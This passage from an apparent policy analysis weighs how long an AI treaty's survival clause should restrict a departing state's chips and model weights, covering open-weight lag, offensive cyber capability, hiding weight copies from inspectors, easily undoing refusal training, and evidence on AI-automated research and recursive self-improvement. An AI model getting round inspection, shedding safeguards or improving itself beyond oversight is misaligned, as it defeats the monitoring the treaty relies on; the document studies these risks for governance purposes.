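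If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 10^23 after two years to remain equally strict. After five years it would have to be 4 × 10^21, which is below the level at which the draft treaty begins monitoring. The 16 H100s that the draft lets anyone keep could complete a run of that size in about a week at 40% of their maximum speed. After twenty years the limit would be 3 × 10^14 FLOP, which one H100 could perform in less than a second. That last figure is not a forecast, because a trend measured over a decade or so cannot support one. But even if efficiency improves only 1.57-fold a year, the 16 chips could reach the twenty-year limit in about five hours.

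Members can lower the limit for themselves at their regular reviews, but a state that has left takes no part in them. Unless the survival clause provides otherwise, that state would probably be bound only by the limit in force when it left, which would become more permissive in practice every year. The clause could make later reductions binding on former members, though few governments would want to accept rules that others write after they leave. It could instead set a schedule in advance, such as dividing the limit by three every year, but the drafters would then have to choose one of the disputed rates of progress. Under that schedule, the limit after five years would be about 400 times too high if progress turned out to be tenfold a year, and 25 times too low if it turned out to be 1.57-fold.

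## How quickly a model kept at exit falls behind

A training limit, however low, does not affect the models a departing state has already trained. Unlike chips, these models do not wear out, and copying them costs almost nothing. According to Barnett, the weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. As long as the state has chips to run it, a kept model is as capable after twenty years as it was when new, and it loses relative value only when someone else has a better one.

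Leading models have fallen behind quickly in recent years. Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score for each model, called the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 126, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. GPT-4 stayed at the top for 352 days. Between then and June 2026, Epoch AI counted 17 more leading models, which held first place for a median of about seven weeks.

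However, a model can lose first place and still be practically as good as the best, because Epoch AI counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error. The rate at which the top score rises is more informative. According to Epoch AI, it has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a model that was the best in the world at exit would be about 28 points behind after two years, which is the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

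### When anyone can download an equal

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for anyone to download. Once an open-weight model matches the one a departing state kept, restricting the state's copy achieves little. The lag between the best open-weight models and the best models overall therefore roughly indicates how long a restriction on weights is worth having.

Epoch AI calculated this lag for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the open-weight model with the highest score so far and found the most recent date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI resampled the test results many times and recalculated both models' scores each time. If the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of the samples, Epoch AI counted it as having caught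 up.

The average lag was four months under a lenient test, and six months when Epoch AI required the open-weight model's central score to be higher. The average gap in scores was 8 points, which would take about seven months to close at 14 points a year. Epoch AI had earlier put the average lag at three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

Even six months may be too short. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. Leading companies also withhold some of their most capable models, and Epoch AI can't score a model without public results. A departing state might have one of these withheld models.

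For a treaty, dangerous skills matter more than general scores. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' ability to attack computer systems. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the best open-weight model was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a longer exercise, models attacked a simulated company network in 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. It kept up with a newer closed model until step 11 and then stalled.

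AISI considers the longer exercises weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also warns that the result does not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jump in hacking ability that the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

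Other estimates are similar. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of Epoch AI's index that covers only hacking skills. Lyptus Research used 291 tasks in a study reported by The Decoder. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts the days open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture in photographs.

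| Source | Skill | Date | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| Raschka | Earlier frontier scores | December 2026 | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 for Amazon Ergo |
| AISI | Hacking | Most of 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI | Hacking | Mid-2026 | 4–7 months |
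| Lyptus Research | Hacking | 2026 | 5.7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |

The lag between countries is also about half a year. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI. If China left the treaty, American companies would therefore probably have better models on the day of exit. If the United States left, it would have the world's best models, and the remaining members would need several months to match them, assuming they were still developing their own.

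### When an equal runs on a gaming card

A state also needs hardware to run the model, and the amount it needs for a given level of ability keeps falling. In its newest estimate of this trend, from August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single Nvidia RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card that cost under $2,500, could run open-weight models as good as the best models of six to 12 months before. Inspectors could not realistically keep track of such cards.

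The estimate assumes that the card's 32 gigabytes of memory can hold a model with up to about 40 billion weights if the user compresses each weight to about half a byte and leaves room for the model's working data. Epoch AI drew one trend line through the best scores of models small enough to fit and another through the best scores overall, then measured the average time between the lines. The average was 6.3 to 7.4 months on three measures based on standard tests, and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers.

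The true lag may be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular tests. Epoch AI also assumed short conversations, while models that reason at length before answering need more memory. In the talk *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) predicted that an RTX 5090 would run a model as good as GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months, around the end of 2027. GLM-5.2 scores slightly below GPT-5.2 on Epoch AI's index, so the forecast implies a lag of about two years for that level of ability. Osman's business is AI that people run on their own hardware, which gives him reason to be optimistic, yet this lag is much longer than Epoch AI's estimate.

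### Old models and new defences

All these lags measure a model's value relative to newer models. A model that can help its owner break into a network keeps that ability after better models appear, and the danger falls only if defences improve.

A model can be well behind the best and still be nearly as useful to an attacker. Vals, an AI evaluation company, had models attack simulated company networks. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model available only to approved users achieved about 81% of the objectives and an open-weight DeepSeek model 73%. The difference was larger in the harder scenario, where the models had to break into one company to reach another. There the OpenAI model achieved 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's 21. But an attempt with DeepSeek's model cost $2–3, compared with $17–46 for OpenAI's,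 so an attacker could afford many more attempts.

Defences against hacking improve because software companies find and fix flaws. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), 21 large organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before the release of Mythos Preview. Once a machine has a fix installed, an old model has one fewer flaw to exploit on it.

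Fixes can also help attackers, since they show where the flaw was. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, GLM-5.2's successor, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. Each attack cost about $1,000 to develop. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that month which strained the people who respond to attacks. Lambert expects the rise in known vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off.

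People disagree about whether defenders can keep up. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* (2026), Clem Delangue, who runs the model-sharing company Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during an intrusion by OpenAI's agents. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous models, replies that a ransomware gang, unlike a hospital, can change tactics within a week. That seems right for institutions with old equipment and few technical staff, which a hostile state could target.

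AISI describes the lag of open-weight models as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before everyone has the same abilities. A survival period could serve the same purpose, but only if other states used it to strengthen their defences. In biology they might make little progress in that time, for the reason Pilz and colleagues gave.

The developer's safeguards would not help much either. Anthropic banned the accounts of people it found using its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026). It could do this because the models run on systems it oversees. A state that has the weights can run the model on its own computers and train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. AISI notes that anyone with the weights can often undo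 refusal training easily.

### Improving a model after exit

A state can also improve an old model, most simply by letting it work longer on each task. The Lyptus study measured models by their time horizon, the length of task they could manage, based on how long the task takes a human. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.3 Codex had a time horizon of 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens per task, and 10.5 hours with ten million. Time horizons in the study had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that pace, the fivefold increase in budget was worth about ten months of progress, with no change to the weights.

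Chips limit how often a state can do this, but ten million tokens is a modest amount. The DumpsterCluster's 128 discarded V100s could produce that many in under two hours with a 70-billion-weight model, but only if they processed many requests at once. More computation also eventually stops helping, as *GATE* assumes.

Further training changes the weights themselves. Qwen2.5 32B, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in September 2024, scored 47% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Claude 3 Opus, a leading model from February 2024, had the same score. In January 2025, DeepSeek released a version of the Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek's much larger R1. This version scored 62% in Epoch AI's data, level with OpenAI's o1-mini from September 2024. On this test, the extra training advanced the model by more than six months of frontier progress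 without increasing the memory it needed.

DeepSeek's own models show a larger gain over a longer time. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, scores 133 on Epoch AI's index, and DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, scores 146. This 13-point gain equals about 11 months of frontier progress, made in just under a year. Epoch AI estimates that V3.2 took only about 27% more total training compute than V3. A state that improved a kept model this quickly would barely fall behind the frontier, but the comparison is only suggestive because the index does not establish that DeepSeek built V3.2 on V3's weights.

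A departing state might do less well. The Qwen model improved by learning from a stronger one, and a state that already held the best available model would have no stronger model to use. It would also need people who know how to do this kind of training. But most published tests probably understate what a determined owner could get from a model. AISI, for example, did not try to adapt its setup to the open-weight models it tested, and thinks its results slightly underestimate them.

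A state can also use existing weights to build new models. It can use them to generate training data, as DeepSeek did with R1 for the Qwen model, or to do some of the research. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could substantially help to develop a harmful successor, even if it could not cause a catastrophe itself. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, but running one takes only a few, so a model that could automate AI research might produce rapid algorithmic progress on a small cluster. The departing state's methods would then improve even if the remaining members had stopped their own research.

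### A matched model and an unmatched one

If a state leaves with a model no better than one anybody can download, banning it from using its own copy would be almost pointless, because it could use the public one. Other states and private groups would also have the same ability. The members would do better to restrict the chips the state could use to run many copies at once or train the model further.

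They would first have to test whether the two models were equally capable of the particular harm the treaty is meant to prevent. A public model with the same general score might be months behind at hacking, and a model that a government had trained on classified weapons data might have no public equal, whatever its general score.

If the state's model was the world's best at exit and companies elsewhere kept releasing open-weight models, one of those models would probably match it within a year. A two-year restriction on the state's weights would then last longer than it was useful. Instead of fixing a number of years, drafters could have the restriction end when an openly available model matched the state's.

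The lags in this section all come from a period in which companies were competing to build better models, so they would not apply if the members restrained frontier development. If the gap were at its early 2026 average when development stopped, the best closed models would be 8 points ahead of the best open-weight ones. Developers could no longer close that gap by training larger models. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, took about 10^25 FLOP to train, ten times the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft. The gap would remain until better methods allowed someone to match the closed models within the limit.

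A departing state with one of the closed models would keep its advantage over anyone with only the open-weight ones. It could also pull ahead of members with equally good models if the treaty barred them from training theirs further. If it improved its model by 13 points in a year, as DeepSeek did between V3 and V3.2, it would lead those members by 11 months of progress at the old pace. The model could then be more valuable at the end of a two-year survival period, in both relative and absolute terms, than when the state left.

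### Copies nobody can count

Inspectors can count chips at exit and again each year, but they cannot count copies of a model's weights. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, so a state that had deleted every copy would have no way to prove it. Part of the difficulty is that developers usually spread many copies of a model over different chips during training and save many intermediate versions. Even tamper-proof logs of the whole process might not account for every copy, because someone could extract the weights by measuring physical signals from the hardware, which would be much easier for the developer than for an outsider.

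Monitoring the chips that run models would help, but only at sites inspectors knew about. The 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues' draft leaves unmonitored have about 1.3 terabytes of memory in total, enough to load a one-terabyte model. Barnett thinks a catastrophically dangerous model could very likely run on an unmonitored cluster. If a developer had trained such a model, he would at least want the developer's chip use monitored and surveillance continued to stop the weights from leaking. He adds that copies might have leaked before the surveillance began, and concludes that preventing the training of such models is far easier than containing them afterwards.

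A survival clause for weights can therefore regulate only what the state does with them, such as running a model in a declared data centre, training it further or passing it to another country. Its drafters cannot assume that they know how many copies exist, or that the number will fall. A state could hide one copy before giving notice, comply with the clause at every site inspectors visited, and retrieve the copy when the period ended. It could then improve that copy with any training methods developed since it left the treaty.

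## Two, five and twenty years tested on a worked case

Suppose a state left an AI treaty at the end of 2025 and kept 10,000 H100s and one frontier model. Under the survival clause, the state may not use the chips for large training runs, and it may run or retrain the model only where inspectors can watch. Both restrictions end on the same day, after two, five or twenty years.

### The assumptions

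At the 2025 price that Epoch AI uses, the chips would cost $260 million, excluding servers and a building. They form a single cluster, and the state adds nothing to it. The cluster is large but no longer exceptional, since the biggest AI data centre in August 2024 already had the computing power of 80,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI.

The chips fail at a rate of 0.04 a year, roughly the rate on Titan. The first table below also uses 0.01, the low end of the measured range, and 0.3, the depreciation rate in *GATE*, as an extreme case.

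Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, so the cluster is 0.05% of the world's total. (Many of those chips had not yet been installed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 12 to 16 million were in use, which would make the share 0.06–0.08%.) The total tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI expects similar growth in 2026, so the case assumes it triples every year. Performance per dollar rises 49% a year.

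The prohibited system takes 10^26 FLOP to train with the methods known at exit, 100 times the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft. Each chip can do 10^15 operations a second, and the state achieves 40% of that. The 40% is a guess at ordinary practice; Scher and colleagues assume 50% when they estimate training costs. Methods improve threefold a year where they can improve freely. A departing state working alone improves them by 30% a year, which is also a guess.

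The model is the best in the world on the day of exit, and its weights take up one terabyte.

### What is left of the cluster

| | At exit | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working chips, failure rate 0.01 | 10,000 | 9,802 (98%) | 9,512 (95%) | 8,187 (82%) |
| Working chips, failure rate 0.04 | 10,000 | 9,231 (92%) | 8,187 (82%) | 4,493 (45%) |
| Working chips, failure rate 0.3 | 10,000 | 5,488 (55%) | 2,231 (22%) | 25 (0.2%) |
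| Cost of the same performance new | $260 million | $117 million (45%) | $35 million (14%) | $89,000 (0.03%) |
| Share of the world's total | 0.05% | 0.005% | 0.0002% | Almost nil |

The rows use the earlier formulas for failures, replacement cost and relative share. For example, at a failure rate of 0.3, the fraction of chips left after twenty years is exp(−6), which leaves 25 chips. The share after two years is 0.05% × exp(−0.08)/3^2, or 0.005%.

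After two years, the cluster has lost 8% of its chips, 55% of its replacement cost and 90% of its share of the world's computing power. Anyone choosing a survival period has to decide which of these losses matters.

The world's total may also be the wrong comparison, because no single rival controls all of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone could use 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, 170 times as many as the departing state. OpenAI's computing power had been growing about fourfold a year. If that continued, the cluster would fall from 0.6% to 0.03% of OpenAI's computing power in two years, which is faster than its share of the world's total would fall.

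The decline is even steeper for running AI agents, which depends heavily on memory and the connections between chips. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity for this work grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power grew 2.6-fold. H100-equivalents measure only arithmetic, so they somewhat overstate how much of this work an old cluster can do.

### How long the prohibited run takes

At exit, the cluster's speed is

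10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second

and the training run takes

10^26 / (4 × 10^18) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds

or about 289 days. If methods improve threefold a year, the state can reach the same capability with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP after two years and 4.1 × 10^23 after five. With every chip still working, these runs would take 32 days and just over one day. If methods do not improve, the run stays at 289 days.

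Chip failures lengthen all of these times a little. The next table includes them, at the rate of 0.04.

| Length of the training run | At exit | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone advances | 289 days | 35 days | 35 hours | 0.02 seconds |
| Restrained frontier | 289 days | 313 days | 353 days | 644 days |
| Only the departing state advances | 289 days | 185 days | 95 days | 3 days |

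In the first row, by the end of the two-year period, the state can train the system about eight times faster than on the day it left the treaty. Its share of the world's computing power has fallen by 90% over the same two years.

The five-year run in that row also needs less than half of the 10^24 FLOP that the draft treaty allows. At threefold progress, the required compute drops below that limit after four years and two months. A five-year clause that kept the exit-day limit in force would therefore stop prohibiting the system about ten months before the clause expired.

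A survival period still delays the system, but by less than its full length, because a run that starts later takes less time. Without a survival period, the state could finish the run 289 days after exit. With a two-year clause, it starts on day 730 and finishes 35 days later, so the clause delays the system by about 16 months rather than the full 24.

If the prohibited system is ten times larger, the same clause buys nothing. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take 7.9 years with the methods known at exit, so the state would do better to wait for improvements. If it waits t years before starting, and sticks with one set of methods once it has started, it finishes after

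t + 7.9·exp(−1.06t) years

where 1.06 is ln 3 minus the failure rate. This total is smallest when the state waits two years and then trains for about 11 months. A two-year survival period would not delay that state by a day, because two years of waiting is already its best plan.

### Why the twenty-year figures mean little

The assumed rates cannot last for twenty years. If they did, 4,500 old chips could train a frontier system in a fiftieth of a second, which will not happen. It is also unlikely that $89,000, the 2025 price of three or four H100s, would buy the performance of 10,000 H100s, as the rates imply.

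Growth in the world's stock would become unaffordable much earlier. Epoch AI expects capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output, and says rapid growth is not guaranteed after that. If a dollar buys 49% more performance each year, chip purchases can triple each year only if spending doubles. Starting from $1 trillion, annual spending would reach about a third of today's world output after five years, and all of it within seven. Even the five-year figure for the cluster's share is therefore doubtful.

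Small errors in a yearly rate also grow over time. After two years, the 90% interval for performance per dollar gives a replacement cost between $94 million and $141 million, which is narrow enough for planning. After twenty years, the interval runs from $10,000 to $555,000.

The failure rate is the only assumption that might roughly hold for twenty years, because compounding it over that period doesn't give an absurd result. However, no record of GPU failures is that long. The argument for a twenty-year survival period has to rest on how long chips physically last, or on how long the other members expect to keep their own limits.

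### Verdicts on the chips

This section uses two somewhat arbitrary standards for whether a period is long enough. For relative value, the cluster's share of the world's computing power must have fallen by 90% when the period ends. For absolute value, the prohibited run must by then take at least two years, which Scher and colleagues consider impractical for a cheater in their draft.

| | Everyone advances | Restrained frontier | Only the departing state advances |
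|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, two years | About right for relative value, too short for absolute | Too short | Too short |
| Chips, five years | Ample for relative value, too short for absolute | Too short | Too short |
| Chips, twenty years | Far too long for relative value, no help with absolute | Nearly long enough for absolute value | Too short |
| Model, two years | More than enough | Too short | Too short |
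| Model, five years | Needlessly long | Too short | Too short |
| Model, twenty years | Needlessly long | Too short | Too short |

When everyone advances, the share falls by 90% in almost exactly two years. A government that worries about military or economic balance could accept that period, but it would rely on the world's stock continuing to triple. Five years is much safer, since the share would fall by 90% even if the stock grew by only 52% a year. Over twenty years, growth of 8% a year would be enough, so for most of that period the treaty would restrict chips that no longer affected the balance.

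None of the three periods solves the problem of absolute value in this situation, and the cluster is more capable at the end of a longer period. A permanent restriction would not do much either if the state could buy the same performance new for $35 million by the fifth year.

If the frontier is restrained, two and five years are both too short. The cluster still has 92% of its original share after two years and 82% after five, if the other members replace their failed chips. The share also understates the state's position, because the members' chips would still be under inspection when the clause ended. The members' halt might go on much longer, as Scher and colleagues expect the halt they propose to last "potentially decades".

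A twenty-year survival period nearly meets the two-year standard. By then the cluster has lost more than half its chips, and the run takes 644 days, about three months too few. If chips failed at a rate of 0.3, nearly all of them would fail within the twenty years. The 25 survivors would need more than 300 years for the run, and inspectors would have spent most of the period guarding chips that no longer worked. At the measured failure rates, however, between 16% and 82% of the chips would still work when the clause ended.

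If only the departing state advances during the survival period, its share of the world's effective compute rises from 0.05% to 0.08% after two years and 0.15% after five, and the run gets shorter each year. A gain of 30% a year for twenty years would give it 4% of the world's effective compute from fewer than half its original chips. The twenty-year figure is unreliable, but the upward direction is clear. A longer clause postpones the danger but makes it greater when the clause ends, unless the clause also restricts research.

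### Verdicts on the model

The model loses its relative value fastest when everyone advances. Epoch AI measured a lag of about four months for open-weight models, so the public would probably have an equally capable model within a year. Restrictions after the first year would achieve almost nothing, unless the model had dangerous skills that no public model shared.

If frontier development is restrained, no other model overtakes this one, so it is worth as much after twenty years as after two. A longer restriction only gives other states more time to build defences.

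In this case, the state still has enough chips to run its model after twenty years. At 16 H100s per copy, the cluster can run 625 copies at exit and, at a failure rate of 0.04, 280 after twenty years. Even at a rate of 0.3, the 25 remaining chips could run one copy, which may be enough for someone planning a single attack. The number of copies matters much more for large-scale work, such as automating AI research, so losing chips would slow the state down there.

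If only the departing state advances, its model improves too. If the state gained 13 index points a year, as DeepSeek did between V3 and V3.2, its model would score 26 points higher after two years than at exit, slightly more than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. An effective clause would stop the state from retraining the model in secret during those two years, but the state could still develop better methods and apply them all once the clause ended.

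### Which assumption changes the result most

The next table starts from the situation in which everyone advances and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Range | Training run after five years | Time for the share to fall by 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35 hours | 2.0 years |
| Failure rate | 0.01 to 0.3 | 30 hours to 5 days | 2.1 to 1.6 years |
| Share of maximum speed achieved | 30% to 50% | 47 to 28 hours | No change |
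| Yearly growth of the world's stock | 2.3 to 3.3 times | No change | 2.6 to 1.9 years |
| World's stock stops growing | – | No change | 58 years |
| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | 1.09 to 10 times | 230 days to 5 minutes | No change |

The growth range runs from 2.3-fold a year, which Epoch AI found for the computing power of Nvidia's chips from 2019, to 3.3-fold a year, which it found for all the major designers since 2022. It makes little difference which figure is right, because a two-year period is slightly too short at one end of the range and slightly too long at the other.

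If growth stops, the time needed for relative decay rises from two years to 58, so a period that was about right becomes almost useless. No other change in the table changes a verdict by itself. Continued growth is also the assumption that an AI treaty is most likely to change.

Algorithmic progress has by far the largest effect on the length of the training run. At the slowest estimate, gains of 9% a year, the run takes 230 days after five years, which is less than at exit. At tenfold a year it takes five minutes, though it is hard to believe that gains could continue at that rate for five years. Judged by absolute value, five years is too short at every estimate in this range, so a better estimate of algorithmic progress would show how serious the problem is but wouldn't change that conclusion.

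The failure rate hardly matters when everyone advances, but it determines the result when the frontier is restrained. At a rate of 0.01, the run would take 93 years to reach the two-year standard. At 0.04 it takes 23 years, and at 0.09, the high end of the measured range, it takes ten. Better data on ageing H100s would therefore be useful almost exclusively to drafters who expect the members to keep their limits.

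How the state uses its chips adds further uncertainty. Epoch AI says leading companies now widely train models with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Training this way would cut the run at exit from 289 days to about 145. Epoch AI also warns that real performance can fall well short of a chip's specifications, which would make the run longer.

The size of the stock matters too. If algorithms improve threefold a year, holding ten times as many chips is equivalent to 2.1 more years of progress. A state with 100,000 H100s could finish the run in 29 days at exit. With a restrained frontier and a failure rate of 0.04, it would take 81 years for chip failures to lengthen that run to the two-year standard, so a twenty-year survival period would no longer be close to long enough.

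Even the conclusion about relative value changes for the largest holder. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. If the United States left the treaty, kept its present stock and bought nothing more, everyone else would have to triple their combined stock every year for just over three years, without American chip designers, to cut the US share by 90%.

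### Staff, power and data

The case assumes the state needs only chips to train a model. It would also need engineers, electricity and training data, and a shortage of any of them would make the run slower than the tables suggest.

Staff would probably make the most difference. A weak team might achieve 20% of the chips' maximum speed instead of 40%, which would double the run at exit to 579 days, and failed attempts could add months. That alone makes a shorter survival period easier to defend, but the state can recruit and train people while the clause is in force, and it has a frontier model to help with some of their work. If the team goes from 20% to 40% in the first two years, that halves the length of the run, on top of the gains from better methods. The danger would then rise more steeply over the survival period, because the staff shortage would lower it more at exit than at the end.

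Power supply would hardly constrain a cluster of this size. Epoch AI lists an H100's maximum power draw as 700 watts, and a data centre typically draws about twice as much as its chips, so the state would need around 14 megawatts. But if a state with a million chips could power only half of them, its run would take twice as long. That would favour a shorter period, provided the state could not build more power stations before the period ended.

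A lack of data would mainly slow the improvement in methods. Newer text was the larger source of gains in Patel and Han's experiment, so a state without access to it should not expect threefold progress a year. If its methods improved 1.57-fold a year, the run would take 127 days after two years and 37 days after five, compared with 35 days and 35 hours at the threefold rate. Both times are still shorter than at exit. However, a state could easily copy text before leaving the treaty.

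The single cluster is the one simplification that probably makes little difference. Scher and Thiergart expect advances in distributed training to let several groups of around 5,000 chips carry out a large run together, so splitting the chips between two distant sites would probably not make them much safer. The state would lose some speed to the slower connections, and inspectors would have two places to watch.

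## How faster AI progress changes the answer

The worked case assumed that methods keep improving threefold a year. They could improve faster, because AI systems now do a growing part of the research that produces better AI. The extreme form of this is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, this has not happened yet and is not inevitable.

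Faster chip progress would allow a shorter survival period, because better chips lower the relative value of older ones, but faster algorithmic progress would call for a longer period, because better methods make the older chips more capable. Better methods can also take effect sooner. A developer can apply a better training method on the day it learns of it, but chip makers have to design, manufacture and deliver a better chip before anyone benefits.

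### Evidence from inside Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervised. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

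To build this index, Anthropic sorted about 15,000 tasks from its July work records into 542 categories, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the level of automation, so the index relies on Claude to assess its own role. The index also measures who does the work, not how quickly results arrive. If Claude writes code faster than people can check it, the speed of checking limits the pace of the work. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

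Evidence on speed is more useful here, and it changed quickly during 2026. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at which AI doubles the pace of progress. In August the company reported publicly that the speed-up had not reached that level. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), a private version of the report put the central estimate only slightly under two. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, read the private version and calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the threshold.

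The review was part of an 11-week examination of Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the main result: since October 2025, the test scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

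On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic announced in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) points out that the company based this conclusion on the models it expects and its overall rate of progress, not on its current models. The day before the filing, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this judgement uncertain.

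Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR warns in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The result also depends on models that Anthropic has not released. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once and then continued as before. Still, the direction is fairly clear, and Anthropic's August position lasted less than three months.

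### From test scores to a yearly factor

METR measured how fast scores rise, while a survival period depends on a, the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. A rough conversion is possible if scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites growth in training compute of four- to fivefold a year. With 4.5-fold growth in compute and threefold progress in methods, effective compute used to grow 13.5-fold a year. If scores now rise 1.9 times as fast and training compute grows as before, then

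ln a = 1.9·ln 13.5 − ln 4.5 = 3.44

which makes a about 31. The ends of METR's interval give 11 and 325.

These figures are only illustrative, because they apply industry-wide growth rates to one company and count every gain in test scores as a gain in efficiency, including gains from training on problems that resemble the tests. But they show why a twofold speed-up matters so much, since doubling the pace at which scores rise squares the yearly growth factor for effective compute. For a company that has accelerated as METR describes, the range starts just above a factor of 10 and includes a factor of 60, which earlier looked like an extreme estimate.

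### Whether the loop can run on a fixed stock

Anthropic sped up while it was adding chips, which a state that left the treaty could not do under an embargo. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a September 2026 paper by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight colleagues, covers almost exactly that state's situation. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress keeps speeding up even when nobody adds researchers or compute.

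On their rough estimates, this happens when

r × x × 6.5 > 1

Here r is the return to research, or how fast algorithmic efficiency grows relative to research effort. Both have grown about threefold a year, so r is about 1. The 6.5 is the number of points a model gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index when efficiency rises by a factor of e (about 2.7). The unknown is x, the proportional gain in research effort from one more point. x must exceed about 0.15, so each point must make research about 15% more productive.

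Cunningham and his colleagues estimate the actual gain at 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than a model from early 2025, and Anthropic staff reported that Claude had made them four times as productive by about the end of that period. Cunningham's team thinks the fourfold figure is too high, so the true gain is probably below 9%. They also think the gain is rising.

Newer reports suggest that it is. METR found that staff using Anthropic's best internal model claimed to be about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what they had claimed with Mythos 5 a few months before. At 15% a point, a doubling takes five points, so the step from Mythos 5 to the internal model met the condition if the internal model is less than five points better and the claims are accurate. Both assumptions are very uncertain, and a researcher's own productivity is only part of research effort, because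 experiments also need chips.

Estimates of how much researchers' work must speed up to double overall AI progress vary widely. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses fivefold and calculates that the AI Futures Project's model implies about eightfold. Anthropic's own estimate implied something like 40-fold. A true twelvefold speedup would therefore be more than enough by the first two estimates but far too little by Anthropic's.

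If the loop is too weak to sustain itself, a state with a fixed stock of chips and a fixed number of researchers would progress more slowly each year. The assumed constant 30% annual improvement in its methods would then be too high for later years. If the loop is strong enough, that rate could be far too low.

### The dispute over compute

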